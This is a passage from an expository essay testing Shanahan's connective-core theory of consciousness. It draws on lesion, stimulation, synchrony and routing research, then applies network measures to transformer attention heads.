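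However, a much larger study by Reber and colleagues (2021), *Cognitive impairment after focal brain lesions is better predicted by damage*, examined two groups of 402 and 102 patients. It compared the participation coefficient of the damaged grey matter with the edge density of the damaged white matter, which measures how many of the brain's connections pass through a given place. Neuroscience News reports that poor cognition was strongly linked to damage to white-matter hubs but only weakly to damage to grey-matter hubs.

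A lesion where many tracts run close together can cut connections between dozens of regions, including many that are not hubs. The 2021 result therefore shows that long-range connections matter for thinking, but it is weaker evidence that they matter because they lead to a few central regions.

### Simulated lesions and metastability

Computer models let researchers remove a hub without the variation found in real injuries. In *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain*, Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues (2009) found that simulated lesions along the midline and near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes changed functional connectivity across much of the brain. Lesions in primary sensory and motor areas had more local effects. This fits a core along the midline, but the study and Shanahan both relied on wiring data from Hagmann's group, so any errors in that data could affect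 both.

Váša, Shanahan and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of lesions on synchrony and metastability in cortical networks*, deleted one node at a time from a model of coupled oscillators wired like the human brain. They tested nine measures of a node's place in the network. Only two predicted how its loss would change the whole network's dynamics: whether the node joined separate modules, and its eigenvector centrality, which is high for nodes whose neighbours are also central. Removing a node that scored highly on either measure lowered overall synchrony and raised metastability.

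Patients with traumatic brain injury, which often stretches and damages axons throughout the white matter, show the opposite change in metastability. Hellyer, Shanahan and colleagues (2015), in *Cognitive flexibility through metastable neural dynamics is disrupted by damage*, found that it was lower in patients than in healthy people. Patients with lower metastability had more white matter damage, processed information more slowly and thought less flexibly.

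Hellyer (2015), in *Complex dynamics of cognitive neural networks within normal and pathological brain states*, a doctoral thesis, gives the methods. There were 63 patients and 26 healthy people. The test of flexibility measured how much people slowed down when they had to alternate between two sequences. Hellyer also built a model of each person's brain with 164 regions. Every model started from the same healthy wiring, and wherever a scan showed a badly damaged tract, the model halved the strength of that connection. These models also had lower metastability when they represented patients. (The thesis calls the same measure "multistability", which illustrates the confusion over terms that Hancock and colleagues later tried to clear up.)

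The two studies can both be right. Váša and colleagues removed a single region, while Hellyer's models weakened many connections without removing any. In Shanahan's original simulation, metastability peaked in a narrow band between disorder and full synchrony. If damage reduced synchrony, a network on the synchronised side of such a peak would become more metastable, while a network at the peak would become less metastable. A theory that predicts only that damage to the core should disturb metastability would still fit either result.

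Metastability can also fall without impairment. In Hellyer's thesis, 16 healthy people had lower metastability during a simple task requiring quick reactions than at rest, yet they answered correctly about 98% of the time. A person may need to stay in one state to focus and leave it to switch focus. The patients were scanned at rest, and the link between their metastability and flexibility is a correlation. Their injuries affected white matter across the brain, so the study does not isolate the effect of damage to the hubs.

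### Stimulating the cortex

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes inside the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where seizures begin. While the person is awake, they can pass a current between two neighbouring contacts and ask what, if anything, the person notices. Raccah, Block and Fox (2021), in *Does the Prefrontal Cortex Play an Essential Role in Consciousness?*, reviewed the results as a test of theories that give the prefrontal cortex an essential role. They argue that if prefrontal regions maintain and broadcast a conscious content, stimulating them should alter or interrupt it. For example, someone looking at a doctor's face should see the face change or lose sight of it.

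In a study of 67 patients and 1,537 sites across the cortex, electrical stimulation produced a noticeable effect about 67% of the time in regions that serve a single sense or movement, such as the primary visual cortex, and least often in the most anterior parts of the prefrontal cortex. Stimulating two other prefrontal areas, the orbitofrontal and anterior cingulate cortex, changes experience fairly reliably, but the effects include emotions, smells and hallucinations that have no clear relation to what is happening around the person.

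The evidence counts more against Dehaene's version of the workspace than against Shanahan's, because Shanahan's core is not mainly prefrontal. The anterior cingulate is also one of the connector hubs on the map he used. Still, he expects a hub to affect processes throughout the brain, so disturbing one should have some effect on whatever coalition occupies the core.

One possible reply is that a current applied to a small patch of a hub is too weak or too unnatural a signal to displace a coalition of many regions. Stimulating the visual cortex could work better because it creates simple visual content, which can compete for the core in the normal way. Raccah and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the current mainly excites neurons, inhibits them or does both, or how far its effects spread. False reports are a smaller concern, since patients almost never report an effect when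 the surgeon only pretends to stimulate.

*Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* covers 660 sites in the cingulate cortex and precuneus, the regions that matter most to Shanahan, in 63 people. In 28 of them, the team also used single pulses to trace which other areas each site affected. The study concerns changes in how people experience their own bodies, which is one kind of content, but stimulating a hub that served all contents should affect many kinds.

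One case comes closer to what Shanahan would predict. In 2014 Guillaume Herbet and colleagues described a patient who stopped responding during awake brain surgery when they stimulated the white matter beneath his left posterior cingulate cortex. He said afterwards that he had been in a dream. He seems to have lost contact with his surroundings but kept having experiences, which would fit Shanahan's distinction between cognitive and dynamical integration. However, a single patient is weak evidence, and the current may have affected tracts that serve other regions.

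### Waking macaques through the thalamus

Stimulation has much larger effects in the central thalamus, a group of nuclei with widespread connections to the cortex. In 2020 Michelle Redinbaugh and colleagues stimulated one of these nuclei in macaques that were under a steady dose of anaesthetic. Stimulation at 50 pulses a second produced signs of waking and made activity in the animals' cortex more like that of an awake brain. The effect depended on the frequency of the pulses and the exact position of the electrode.

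Jordy Tasserie and colleagues reported a similar result in 2022. Their macaques woke when the current was on and became unresponsive again when it was turned off. During stimulation, activity moved through a wider range of patterns across the macaques' brains, which again responded to unexpected changes in a series of sounds. Stimulating a different part of the thalamus, the ventrolateral nucleus, had none of these effects.

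Later work extended the method to people who were already conscious. In 2023 Nicholas Schiff and colleagues implanted electrodes in the central thalamus of six people with lasting cognitive problems after a brain injury. The five who completed the trial became about 32% faster on average at a task of switching between numbers and letters. The trial was small and had no separate control group, but it suggests that the central thalamus supports flexible thinking as well as wakefulness.

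### Do alternative paths save the hypothesis?

Focal damage to a hub in the cortex usually impairs thought without ending consciousness. All of Warren's patients were well enough to take a long series of tests. Raccah and colleagues note that surgeons have removed parts of the prefrontal cortex with little apparent change in the patient's experience. But a tiny lesion in the brainstem can cause coma. In 2016 David Fischer and colleagues compared 12 brainstem lesions that had caused coma with 24 that had not. Ten of the 12 damaged the same region of about two cubic millimetres, compared with only one of the 24.

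Shanahan replies that a network usually has several paths between any two nodes, so losing one hub need not cut anything off. In the twelve-node network, if A1 is the only hub in its group, losing it isolates the other three members. But if each group has two hubs, each linked to all four hubs in the other groups, signals from A3 and A4 can go through A2 when A1 fails. No distance between the surviving nodes increases, though the number of links between group A and the rest falls from eight to four. A brain like this would stay connected but have less capacity, which could explain why patients remain conscious but think less well.

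The reply works only if the alternative paths go through other hubs. Shanahan describes the core as a bottleneck that forces processing into a series, which is why only one coalition can win. If signals could easily go around the whole core, they could do so in a healthy brain too, and a second coalition could use those routes while the first held the hubs. More paths outside the core would make lesions less of a problem for the hypothesis, but they would also weaken the case for a single winner.

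Without a stated limit, the reply also makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because whenever a patient with hub damage remained conscious, a defender could say that enough of the core had survived. To avoid this, Shanahan would have to list the hubs in advance and say how many must fail before distant regions can no longer form new coalitions. The hypothesis would then predict that damage below this threshold mostly slows people down or makes new tasks harder, while damage above it ends the ability to combine skills but leaves old habits intact.

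Strokes rarely destroy the set of regions needed to test the hypothesis, so the best test would be to briefly silence several hubs at once in an animal. Brains also adapt after an injury, and a patient tested years later may have found new ways to do things. *Metastable dynamics emerge from local excitatory–inhibitory homeostasis in the cortex at rest* simulates this adaptation. It removes all the connections of one node and records the activity, then records it again after each region has restored its balance of excitation and inhibition. A temporary lesion would let researchers measure the effects of the damage before this rebalancing begins.

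### A core that includes the thalamus

Shanahan could also extend the core beyond the telencephalon to include the central thalamus, which would explain why stimulation there has such large effects.

Adding the thalamus to the connective core would explain less about lesions than it might seem to. Strokes in the thalamus can severely reduce wakefulness, but Hindman and colleagues reported in 2018 that the strokes that do so also extend into the brainstem. The brainstem would be a strange addition to the core, since much of its influence on wakefulness comes from chemical signals that change how excitable the cortex is. Raccah and colleagues distinguish what constitutes consciousness from what merely enables it, as blood flow does. The brainstem, and perhaps the central thalamus, may enable the cortex to form coalitions without being a place where coalitions compete.

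The thalamus also fits the definition of a core poorly. It consists of many nuclei, although wiring maps often treat it as one node, and the excitatory neurons in different nuclei have few direct connections with one another. Shanahan's argument for a single winning coalition relies on dense links among the hubs, so thalamic nuclei would have to synchronise through the cortex.

Recording from the central thalamus and disturbing it could help decide between the two roles. If it belongs to the core, its activity should differ according to which coalition has won, and disturbing it in an awake animal should disrupt the exchange of particular contents between distant regions. If it only keeps the cortex excitable, its activity could be much the same whatever the animal is attending to.

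## Recordings and models of how signals are routed

Lesions show which abilities depend on a region, but not which paths signals take through an intact brain. There are two accounts of how one content could reach the whole brain. In the first, a few hubs, because of their position in the network, broadcast every content, whether a face or a melody. In the second, the content or the task opens the paths, much as attention does in transformers, so a region can broadcast at one moment and only receive at the next.

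### Can any region broadcast?

Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013), in *Global Workspace Dynamics*, defend the second account. They conclude that no single anatomical hub could be the workspace, because a person is conscious of an almost unlimited range of contents over time. They look instead for a "functional hub", a capacity to bind signals together and pass them on that can arise anywhere in the cortex and thalamus. When someone sees a single star on a dark night, the broadcast might start in the primary visual cortex, which has the finest spatial detail. It might start in the temporal areas that recognise objects when someone sees a coffee cup, and in non-sensory areas such as the prefrontal cortex when someone feels they know a word but can't recall it.

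Each broadcast lasts roughly 100 to 200 milliseconds. Two at once would interfere, so only one can succeed in that time. This explains why consciousness is narrow without assuming a bottleneck in the wiring. Shanahan instead attributes the competition to the hubs' limited capacity. If interference alone can limit consciousness to one content at a time, its narrowness is not evidence of a connective core.

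Baars and colleagues also doubt that highly connected structures such as the amygdala, or the claustrum (a thin sheet of cells beneath the cortex), could carry enough visual detail, because the centre of each retina has about a million receptors and a person can see one faint star. This objection is weaker against a core of several large cortical regions. In Shanahan's account, the visual areas also belong to the winning coalition, so the hubs need only enough information to make the right processes respond, not a full copy of the image.

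In Shanahan's hypothesis, the connective core keeps the same brain regions, while synchrony determines which processes can influence one another through it. Evidence that hubs change which regions they couple with therefore doesn't count against the hypothesis. The two accounts differ on whether new couplings between distant processes always pass through the same regions.

In the version of the twelve-node network with three hubs, for example, everything A2 sends to another group leaves through A1. In the version without hubs, the path depends on the destination, because the shortest path from A2 to B2 is through A1 but the shortest path to C2 is through A3.

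### How synchrony could open a path

Fries's hypothesis, communication through coherence, explains how paths could change over fixed wiring. Coherence means that two rhythms keep a consistent phase relationship. The mechanism has four steps:

1. Excitatory neurons in a population excite their inhibitory neighbours, which silence them for a few milliseconds. When the inhibition wears off, the cycle starts again. In the gamma band, roughly 30 to 100 cycles per second, a 40 Hz rhythm has a cycle of 25 milliseconds.
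2. The population is therefore easy to excite at one point in each cycle and hard to excite at another.
3. Spikes from a sender whose rhythm has the right phase arrive when the receiver is easy to excite, and have a large effect.
4. Spikes from a rival sender with a different phase arrive during the inhibition and have little effect.

A simple rule illustrates the principle. Let φ be the point in the receiver's cycle at which a spike arrives, with the peak of excitability at 0:

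effect of a spike = 1 + cos φ

Suppose two senders fire equally strongly, but one's signal arrives at the peak of the receiver's rhythm and the other's arrives half a cycle later. Their effects are 2 and 0. If the receiver's rhythm shifts by half a cycle, only the second signal gets through, although no connection has changed. If both signals arrive a quarter of a cycle from the peak, each has an effect of 1, and the receiver gets a mixture.

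Under this rule, only spikes that arrive exactly at the trough have no effect, so a receiver could not block many competing inputs with different phases. Akam and Kullmann (2012), in *Efficient "Communication through Coherence" Requires Oscillations Structured to Minimize Interference between Signals*, consider it unclear whether the mechanism can in principle transfer information both reliably and selectively. As their title indicates, they think it needs oscillations structured to keep interference low.

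A further problem for broadcast is that signals take longer to reach more distant targets. If signals travel at 10 metres per second, a hub's spikes reach a target 2 centimetres away after 2 milliseconds and one 10 centimetres away after 10. The 8-millisecond difference is almost a third of a 40 Hz cycle. For the spikes to reach both targets at their peaks, the targets would have to oscillate at different phases. At 10 Hz, the same difference is only 8% of a cycle, so a slow rhythm would suit brain-wide broadcast better.

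### Binocular rivalry in a spiking model

In *Establishing communication between neuronal populations through competitive entrainment*, Wildie and Shanahan (2012) tested whether this mechanism can select one of two signals. Their model has two source populations of 1,000 excitatory neurons each, which both send signals to a third population of the same size. Each source represents a line at a different angle, and the neurons that prefer that angle fire most strongly.

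When the target had no rhythm, it represented both lines equally. Wildie and Shanahan then gave it an external 40 Hz rhythm. The target represented the line whose signals arrived in phase with this rhythm and largely filtered out the other. Selection worked best when the two sources were half a cycle apart. When they had the same phase, no rhythm in the target could separate them.

In one version of the model, 200 inhibitory neurons produced the target's rhythm, so nothing outside the network determined which source was selected. The source with the more coherent rhythm was more likely to entrain the target, meaning to bring the target's rhythm into step with its own. Wildie and Shanahan searched a grid of 41 × 41 × 41 combinations of connection strengths and delays and found a continuous region in which selection worked. Selection also worked when they replaced their simple model neurons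 with more realistic ones.

When the two sources were equally coherent, the target alternated between them. Something similar happens in binocular rivalry, when each eye sees a different image and a person sees first one and then the other. The model reproduced several features of rivalry in people:

- The lengths of the periods had a single peak and a long tail, with a mean of one to two seconds.
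- The length of one period did not predict the length of the next.
- Weakening one source mainly lengthened the periods in which the other dominated.
- Strengthening both sources made the alternation faster.

The last two tests treat a source's coherence as equivalent to an image's contrast, which is a reasonable assumption for a model of competition.

The result supports Shanahan's claim that synchrony can produce a single temporary winner. However, random input drives the switching, and more noise makes it faster, so Hancock and colleagues would call the system multistable rather than metastable. Models without rhythms can also produce rivalry. The simulation has no hubs and no signals from the target back to the sources. It therefore shows competition for one receiver rather than for a whole core, and it doesn't include broadcast.

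### Does coherence cause communication or result from it?

Many recordings show more coherence between areas when an animal attends to a stimulus, as expected if coherence opened the path between them. *A mechanism for inter-areal coherence through communication* (Schneider, Broggini and colleagues, 2021) proposes instead that communication produces the coherence. Researchers often measure coherence between field potentials, which include the currents that incoming spikes produce. A strong rhythm in the sending area therefore appears in the receiving area's field potential, even if the receiving area's own neurons do not fire in step with it.

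A minimal model shows how this works. Let S be the power of the sender's rhythm, w the strength of the connection, and N the power of the receiver's unrelated activity at the same frequency. Then

coherence² = w²S / (w²S + N)

If w is 0.5 and N is 1, increasing S from 1 to 9 raises the squared coherence from 0.20 to 0.69, even though the connection has not changed and the receiver has no rhythm that could open or close a path.

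Schneider and colleagues combined simulations with optogenetics, a technique for controlling neurons with light. They found that incoming synaptic signals explained coherence better than entrainment of the receiver's spikes did. Changes in coherence with attention might have a similar explanation. In simulations by Dowdall, Schneider and Vinck (2023), *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts*, the peak frequency of the sender's rhythm largely determined these changes, and attention is known to shift this frequency.

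Defenders of communication through coherence can reply that a rhythm may affect transmission even if part of the measured coherence is a by-product. *Cortical gamma-band resonance preferentially transmits coherent input* (2021) reports an experiment in which randomly varying light drove neurons in the visual cortex. The cortex passed on the gamma-frequency parts of this signal best. This is causal evidence that timing affects transmission, but it comes from a local circuit, not from two distant areas competing to influence a third.

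The two explanations are compatible. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* (2026) describes a circuit in which two visual areas communicate most strongly at the frequencies where their coherence peaks, because one mechanism produces both effects. In *Principles of large-scale neural interactions* (2023), Vinck, Uran and colleagues consider oscillatory synchronisation as just one of four mechanisms of flexible communication. To show that synchrony helps signals get through, an experimenter would have to shift the receiver's phase while keeping the sender's strength and frequency constant, and measure how much information reaches the receiver. *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* (2024) concludes that definitive causal evidence is still lacking.

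If synchrony routes signals through the connective core, it has to do so at the hubs in particular. Madan Mohan, Varley and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Evaluating oscillatory mechanisms underlying flexible neural communication in the human brain*, using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They looked for unusually large events in one region's signal and tested whether these predicted activity in connected regions after a suitable delay. They then compared this estimate of communication with phase coherence in the same one-second windows.

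In 30 people at rest, coherence was most closely related to communication in regions that process a single sense or movement, and less closely in regions that combine many kinds of information. The rank correlation between a region's position on the scale from the first kind to the second and the strength of this relationship was −0.52 in the alpha band and −0.50 in the high gamma band. Many of the proposed core hubs are regions that combine information, where Shanahan's hypothesis depends most on synchrony. But the method estimates communication and coherence from the same recordings and detects only linear relationships, so it could miss a more complicated use of rhythm in the hubs.

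There may also be no single map of synchronous hubs, because a region could be a hub in one rhythm but not in another. Vezoli, Vinck and colleagues (2021), in *Brain rhythms define distinct interaction networks with differential dependence on anatomy*, compared 105 pairs of areas and found a different network for each rhythm, some following the anatomy more closely than others.

### A router for unfamiliar tasks

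In *The Brain's Router*, Zylberberg, Fernández Slezak and colleagues (2010) modelled routing without relying on coherence. Their network has about 20,000 spiking neurons and 46 million connections. Two sensory systems, such as sight and hearing, send signals to a shared population of neurons called the router, which can pass them to several possible responses.

A separate population of task-setting neurons represents the instruction, such as "press the left button for a high tone". These neurons excite only the router neurons that link the relevant stimulus to the correct response. The excited router neurons can then add up the sensory signal until they reach a threshold and trigger the response. If the task-setting neurons don't excite them, the same stimulus still strongly activates the sensory areas but produces no action.

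The task-setting neurons for different tasks inhibit each other, so the router handles one task at a time. This accounts for the psychological refractory period, the delay in a person's second response when two tasks follow each other closely. In a simplified version, each task needs 100 milliseconds for perception, 200 for the router and 100 for movement:

| Time between the two stimuli | Wait for the router | Second reaction time |
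|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 200 ms | 600 ms |
| 50 ms | 150 ms | 550 ms |
| 150 ms | 50 ms | 450 ms |
| 200 ms or more | None | 400 ms |

The first reaction time is 400 milliseconds in every row. In the first three rows, taking 50 milliseconds longer to recognise the second stimulus does not delay the second response, because recognition finishes while the router is still busy. Human reaction times show both effects, and the full model reproduces them.

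The same network produces the attentional blink, in which people miss the second of two targets shown in quick succession. Zylberberg and colleagues added a mask that made the memory of the second stimulus fade faster. With the stimuli 50 milliseconds apart, the network responded correctly to the second in 49% of trials, compared with 90% at 500 milliseconds. Making the first stimulus 10% stronger raised accuracy on the second from 49% to 76%, because the router finished with the first sooner.

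Dual-task experiments were a possible test of whether coalitions share the core or one takes it over completely. The first response comes at normal speed and the second is delayed, which fits a takeover. But participants are usually told to respond in a fixed order, and the delay shows a bottleneck in choosing responses, which may not be the same as a bottleneck in consciousness.

The model also gives a better reason for a single winner than the fact that an animal has only one body. The model uses a separate group of neurons for every pairing of a stimulus with a response, so 100 stimuli and 100 responses would need 10,000 groups. A real router would have to reuse its neurons in different patterns. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 represent one rule, 3 and 4 another, and 1 and 3 a third. If the first two rules are active together, all four neurons fire, so the pattern for the third rule is also present.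 Allowing only one rule at a time prevents such errors.

The router combines the two accounts of broadcast because the same population serves every task, as a fixed core would, while the path through it depends on the task. In his 2012 paper, Shanahan cites the model to illustrate how the core could connect processes. However, the shared router and the inhibition between tasks are both part of the model's design, so its success doesn't show that the brain has either.

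### Do the hubs stay the same from task to task?

In 2013 Michael Cole and colleagues looked for hubs that change which brain regions they connect with. They used fMRI to scan 15 people performing 64 tasks, made by combining 12 rules. A task might require judging whether two words both named sweet things and then pressing a button with a particular finger. Many of the combinations were new to the participants.

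For each region, the team measured how much its functional connections varied between tasks. Suppose a region's connections to two others have strengths of 0.8 and 0.2 in one task and 0.2 and 0.8 in another. The total is 1.0 in both tasks, so measuring only the total would miss the change in which connection is stronger. The most variable connections belonged to the frontoparietal network, a set of prefrontal and parietal regions involved in controlling behaviour. The team could identify which task a person was doing from the pattern of these connections.

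Shanahan expects hubs to behave this way when coalitions change, and the behavior fits his expectation that the core matters most for new combinations. Baars and colleagues also expect paths to change with the task. But functional connectivity doesn't show whether other regions communicate through the frontoparietal network or the network simply takes part in every task.

Gustavo Deco, Diego Vidaurre and Morten Kringelbach searched for what stays the same. In 2021 they analysed fMRI recordings from 1,003 people at rest and during seven tasks. To estimate the flow of information from region X to region Y, they calculated how much the past of X helps to predict the future of Y beyond what Y's own past provides:

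flow from X to Y = [I(both pasts; future Y) − I(past Y; future Y)] / I(both pasts; future Y)

If Y's past provides 0.6 bits about its future and the two pasts together provide 0.8, the flow is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The team then looked for a functional rich club, a set of regions that receive information from much of the brain and are especially closely connected to one another by these flows. The structural rich club depends only on the wiring.

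Several regions, including the precuneus, posterior cingulate cortex and hippocampus, belonged to the functional rich club in all eight conditions. Chance would almost never produce this overlap. If a fifth of 80 regions were chosen at random for each condition, the expected number common to all eight would be 80 × 0.2⁸, or about 0.0002. But the conditions were not independent and could share errors. For example, if blood flow responds late in some regions, the estimated direction of signal flow could be wrong in the same way in every condition.

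This is the most direct support for a fixed set of hubs in working brains, and two of these regions lie close to the midline, where Shanahan placed the core. But looking for regions common to all conditions leaves out any that broadcast only in some. Receiving information from many regions also doesn't prove that a region sends it back to them. The list also overlaps little with Cole's frontoparietal network. The midline regions may collect information while the frontoparietal regions direct it according to the task. This would resemble Luppi and colleagues' division into gateways and broadcasters.

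### The Cogitate experiment

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the Cogitate consortium's test of what happens when someone sees a particular picture. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data.

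The 256 participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and responded only to a few chosen targets. The pictures were always clearly visible. The consortium used fMRI for 120 people, MEG for 102 and electrodes inside the skull for 34.

| Question | Prediction of the workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does prefrontal activity carry the content? | Yes, for both category and orientation | Category yes, orientation mostly no |
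| Does ignition occur when a picture appears and again when it disappears? | Yes, both times | Generally not when it disappeared |
| Do distant areas synchronise according to content? | Yes, prefrontal cortex with high-level visual areas | Yes, between frontal and early visual areas |

For the first question, the team trained a program to distinguish faces from objects using electrode recordings. It learned from trials in which these pictures were irrelevant to the task and was tested on trials in which they were relevant, so it couldn't succeed by detecting the task. With prefrontal electrodes it was right about 70% of the time (guessing would give 50%), but for only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. With electrodes towards the back of the brain it was right more than 95% of the time, for about as long as the picture was visible.

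People could see which way a face was turned, yet recordings from the prefrontal cortex showed little sign of this information. This is a problem if broadcast means copying the whole content into the prefrontal cortex, but less of a problem for Shanahan, who allows a hub to send different signals to different areas. Electrodes also sample only a small fraction of neurons, so they may have missed some of the information.

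The missing second ignition is harder to explain. The workspace theory predicts one because the content of consciousness changes when a picture gives way to a blank screen. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) argues that insensitive measurements cannot explain its absence, because other areas responded strongly when pictures disappeared and the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when they appeared. A defender of the theory could reply that people hardly notice the disappearance of a picture they don't need. Researchers could test this by asking participants to watch for the disappearance.

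The synchrony is evidence of long-distance interaction, though not between the areas the theory had named. If Schneider and colleagues are right, it may show only that signals travelled between these areas, not that synchrony enabled them to. A prediction of integrated information theory, the other theory in the test, also failed, because the areas at the back of the brain did not show the sustained synchrony it predicted.

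None of this directly tests a connective core, because Ferrante and colleagues compared the prefrontal cortex with posterior cortex, and both contain hubs as well as ordinary regions. They also point out that supporters of either theory could keep its central idea but change where in the brain they place it.

### How does a signal find its way?

The share of shortest paths that cross the rich club measures its traffic only if signals take those paths. For a signal at A2 to take the shortest path to B2, something would have to select A1 rather than A3 as the next step. That requires a map of the whole network, which no neuron has. *Routing in the brain* (Graham, 2014) says that models of brain networks often include hidden assumptions about routing or leave it out.

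In a 2023 review, Caio Seguin, Olaf Sporns and Andrew Zalesky compared models of signal routing that require different amounts of information about the network. In navigation, each node passes a signal to the neighbour physically closest to the destination, so it needs only local information about positions. In diffusion, the signal follows links at random. In other models, the signal spreads along many paths at once.

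| Model | What a node must know | From A2 to B2 with three hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | The whole network | 3 steps |
| Navigation | Where the destination and its own neighbours are | 3 steps if the hubs are closest to the other groups |
| Random walk | Nothing | 35 steps on average |
| Copying to every neighbour | Nothing | 3 steps, but every other node receives it too |

A random walk takes so long because even when the signal reaches A1, three of A1's five links lead back into group A. Over a long walk, the share of visits a node receives depends only on its number of links. Each hub gets 5/42, or 12%, and each ordinary node gets 3/42, or 7%. A provincial hub with five links would get the same 12% as a connector hub, so the two could not be distinguished by their total traffic.

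Diffusion also removes the advantage of having hubs in this example. The mean shortest path is the same with and without hubs, but a random walk, averaged over all pairs of nodes, takes 24.5 steps with hubs and 21.6 without them, because each group in the version without hubs has two exits instead of one.

If every node copies a signal to all its neighbours, the signal reaches the whole network within three steps in both versions. Hubs still help slightly, since a signal that starts at A1 reaches everything in two steps when A1 is a hub and three when it isn't. Broadcasting this way requires neither hubs nor a map, but all the nodes are soon passing on copies, and two signals sent at once would get mixed up. The network therefore still needs some form of selection, whether by rhythm, task or competition.

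If a hub is the only exit from its group, signals leaving the group must pass through it, whichever model is correct. In a cortex as densely connected as the macaque's, however, signals may have many ways around a hub. The amount of traffic through the hubs then depends on how strong the connections are and how signals travel.

In another study from 2023, Seguin and colleagues tested these models against recordings of the brain's responses to about 29,000 single electrical pulses, delivered to 550 people with implanted electrodes. Communication models based on wiring maps helped predict where a pulse's effects appeared, so the wiring shapes how a signal spreads, even to regions with no direct connection to its source. But an artificial pulse carries no meaningful content, so it can't show whether content opens some paths and closes others. Madan Mohan and colleagues write that network models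 describe the possible routes, and that rhythms may determine which of them signals use.

### An experiment that could separate the two accounts

The accounts differ most clearly over what happens when the experimenter silences the same regions for different kinds of content. Suppose monkeys learn to report a faint picture, a faint sound and a remembered location, using either a practised rule or one they have just learned for each. The researchers choose the hubs beforehand from a wiring map, along with control regions that have as many connections, but mostly within their own modules.

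On some trials, the researchers silence either the hubs or the control regions for about 200 milliseconds, starting just after the first local response to the stimulus or just after the cue to recall the location. Electrodes in distant areas record whether information about the content still arrives there. The researchers also check that the initial responses are normal and the animals stay alert, since silencing that made them drowsy would not show anything about routing.

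If fixed hubs carry every broadcast, silencing them should stop all three kinds of content from spreading, and silencing the control regions should have much less effect. If the route depends on the content, different regions should matter for each kind. Silencing the regions that pictures depend on might then leave sounds unaffected, even if those regions are major hubs.

Shanahan's version also predicts that silencing the hubs would impair reports under the new rule much more than under the practised one, because practised coalitions have their own connections. If it impaired both equally, the hubs might carry broadcasts in general but would not have the special role in new combinations that he gives them. If it impaired neither, the result would count against him only if the researchers had stated in advance how many hubs they needed to silence.

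Animal studies of this kind are becoming more practical. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published plans to test the two theories from the Cogitate study in monkeys and mice. To test the connective core as well, such experiments would have to select brain regions by their position in the network, not only by whether they are at the front or back.

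## Network measurements of artificial neural networks

In an artificial neural network, researchers can read every connection weight and record every unit, which no method allows in a brain. They still have to choose what counts as a node or a link. For a language model, this choice can determine whether the network has a hub before any measurements are made.

### How a transformer works

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers called a vector. The vector passes through a series of layers. Each layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result:

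new vector = old vector + output of the layer

This running total is called the residual stream, and each token has its own. Layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, so the first layer's output is still available to the last layer.

Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a query for the current token and compares it with the keys of that token and all earlier ones. It copies more from tokens whose keys match the query better, and adds the resulting mixture to the current token's stream. Each layer also has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, this part consists of many smaller networks called experts, and only a few of them process each token.

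A layer usually has many heads that work in parallel, so a head can use the output of heads in earlier layers but not the output of other heads in the same layer.

### Twelve heads, two networks

If we ignore the feed-forward parts, we can draw a small transformer with four layers and three attention heads per layer as a network in which the residual stream is one node and each head is another. Every head reads from the stream and writes to it, so the network is a star, with each of the 12 heads linked only to the stream.

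Another method omits the stream and links two heads if one can read the other's output. Each head is then linked to all nine heads in the other layers.

| Measure | Stream as a node | Heads linked to later heads |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 13 | 12 |
| Links | 12 | 54 |
| Highest degree | 12 | 9 |
| Lowest degree | 1 | 9 |
| Mean path length | 1.85 | 1.18 |
| Mean clustering | 0 | 0.75 |
| Highest betweenness | 1 | 0.02 |

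The same transformer has a perfect hub in the first drawing and no hubs at all in the second.

The stream fits Shanahan's definitions badly, even as the perfect hub of a star network. A connector hub must join different modules, but dividing a star into modules always gives a modularity below zero. An algorithm that maximizes modularity would therefore put everything into one module and give the stream a participation of 0. If the researcher instead treats each layer as a module, the stream's participation is 0.75, the maximum for four modules. In either case, the star cannot have a rich club, because the stream has no other hub to link to.

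Adding directions to the second drawing makes the heads differ, but only because of their positions. First-layer heads send to nine heads and receive from none, while last-layer heads do the reverse. A search for broadcasters and collectors would therefore find both, whatever the model had learned.

The stream also lacks the limited capacity that makes coalitions compete in Shanahan's theory. Suppose it has only two dimensions. If one head writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 2), the stream holds their sum, (3, 2). A later head can read just the 3 or just the 2, so the two messages do not interfere. A real stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and can carry many messages at once. It can still get crowded, but the architecture does not force one message to exclude the others.

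### Learned hubs and their null networks

Both drawings look the same before and after training. Hubs that a model has learned can appear only in its weights or its activity.

A head's weights determine which directions in the stream it reads from and writes to. The strength of a link between two heads can therefore be measured by the overlap between what one writes and what the other reads. If one second-layer head read everything the first layer wrote, and all later heads read only what that head wrote, it would be a bottleneck, even though the architecture allows every other head to bypass it.

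The usual null network, made by swapping the ends of links, does not work for the architecture. No other network has the same degrees as the star, so swapping cannot produce a different one. In the second drawing, swaps would join heads in the same layer, which is impossible in a transformer, and forbidding those links leaves only the original network.

A suitable null network for learned weights keeps the layers and shuffles the weights within each layer. An untrained copy of the model is a second baseline that shows what the architecture produces without learning.

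Networks built from activity correlations need a different method of making randomized copies, because correlations constrain one another. If head A has a correlation of 0.8 with head B, and B has a correlation of 0.8 with head C, the correlation between A and C must be at least 0.28. Correlation networks therefore tend to contain triangles. Swapping links ignores this constraint and produces copies with too little clustering, which makes the original look more clustered than it should. A better method is to shift each head's recording by a random number of tokens and recalculate all the correlations. This keeps each head's pattern of activity but breaks its alignment with the others.

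### Earlier work on small networks

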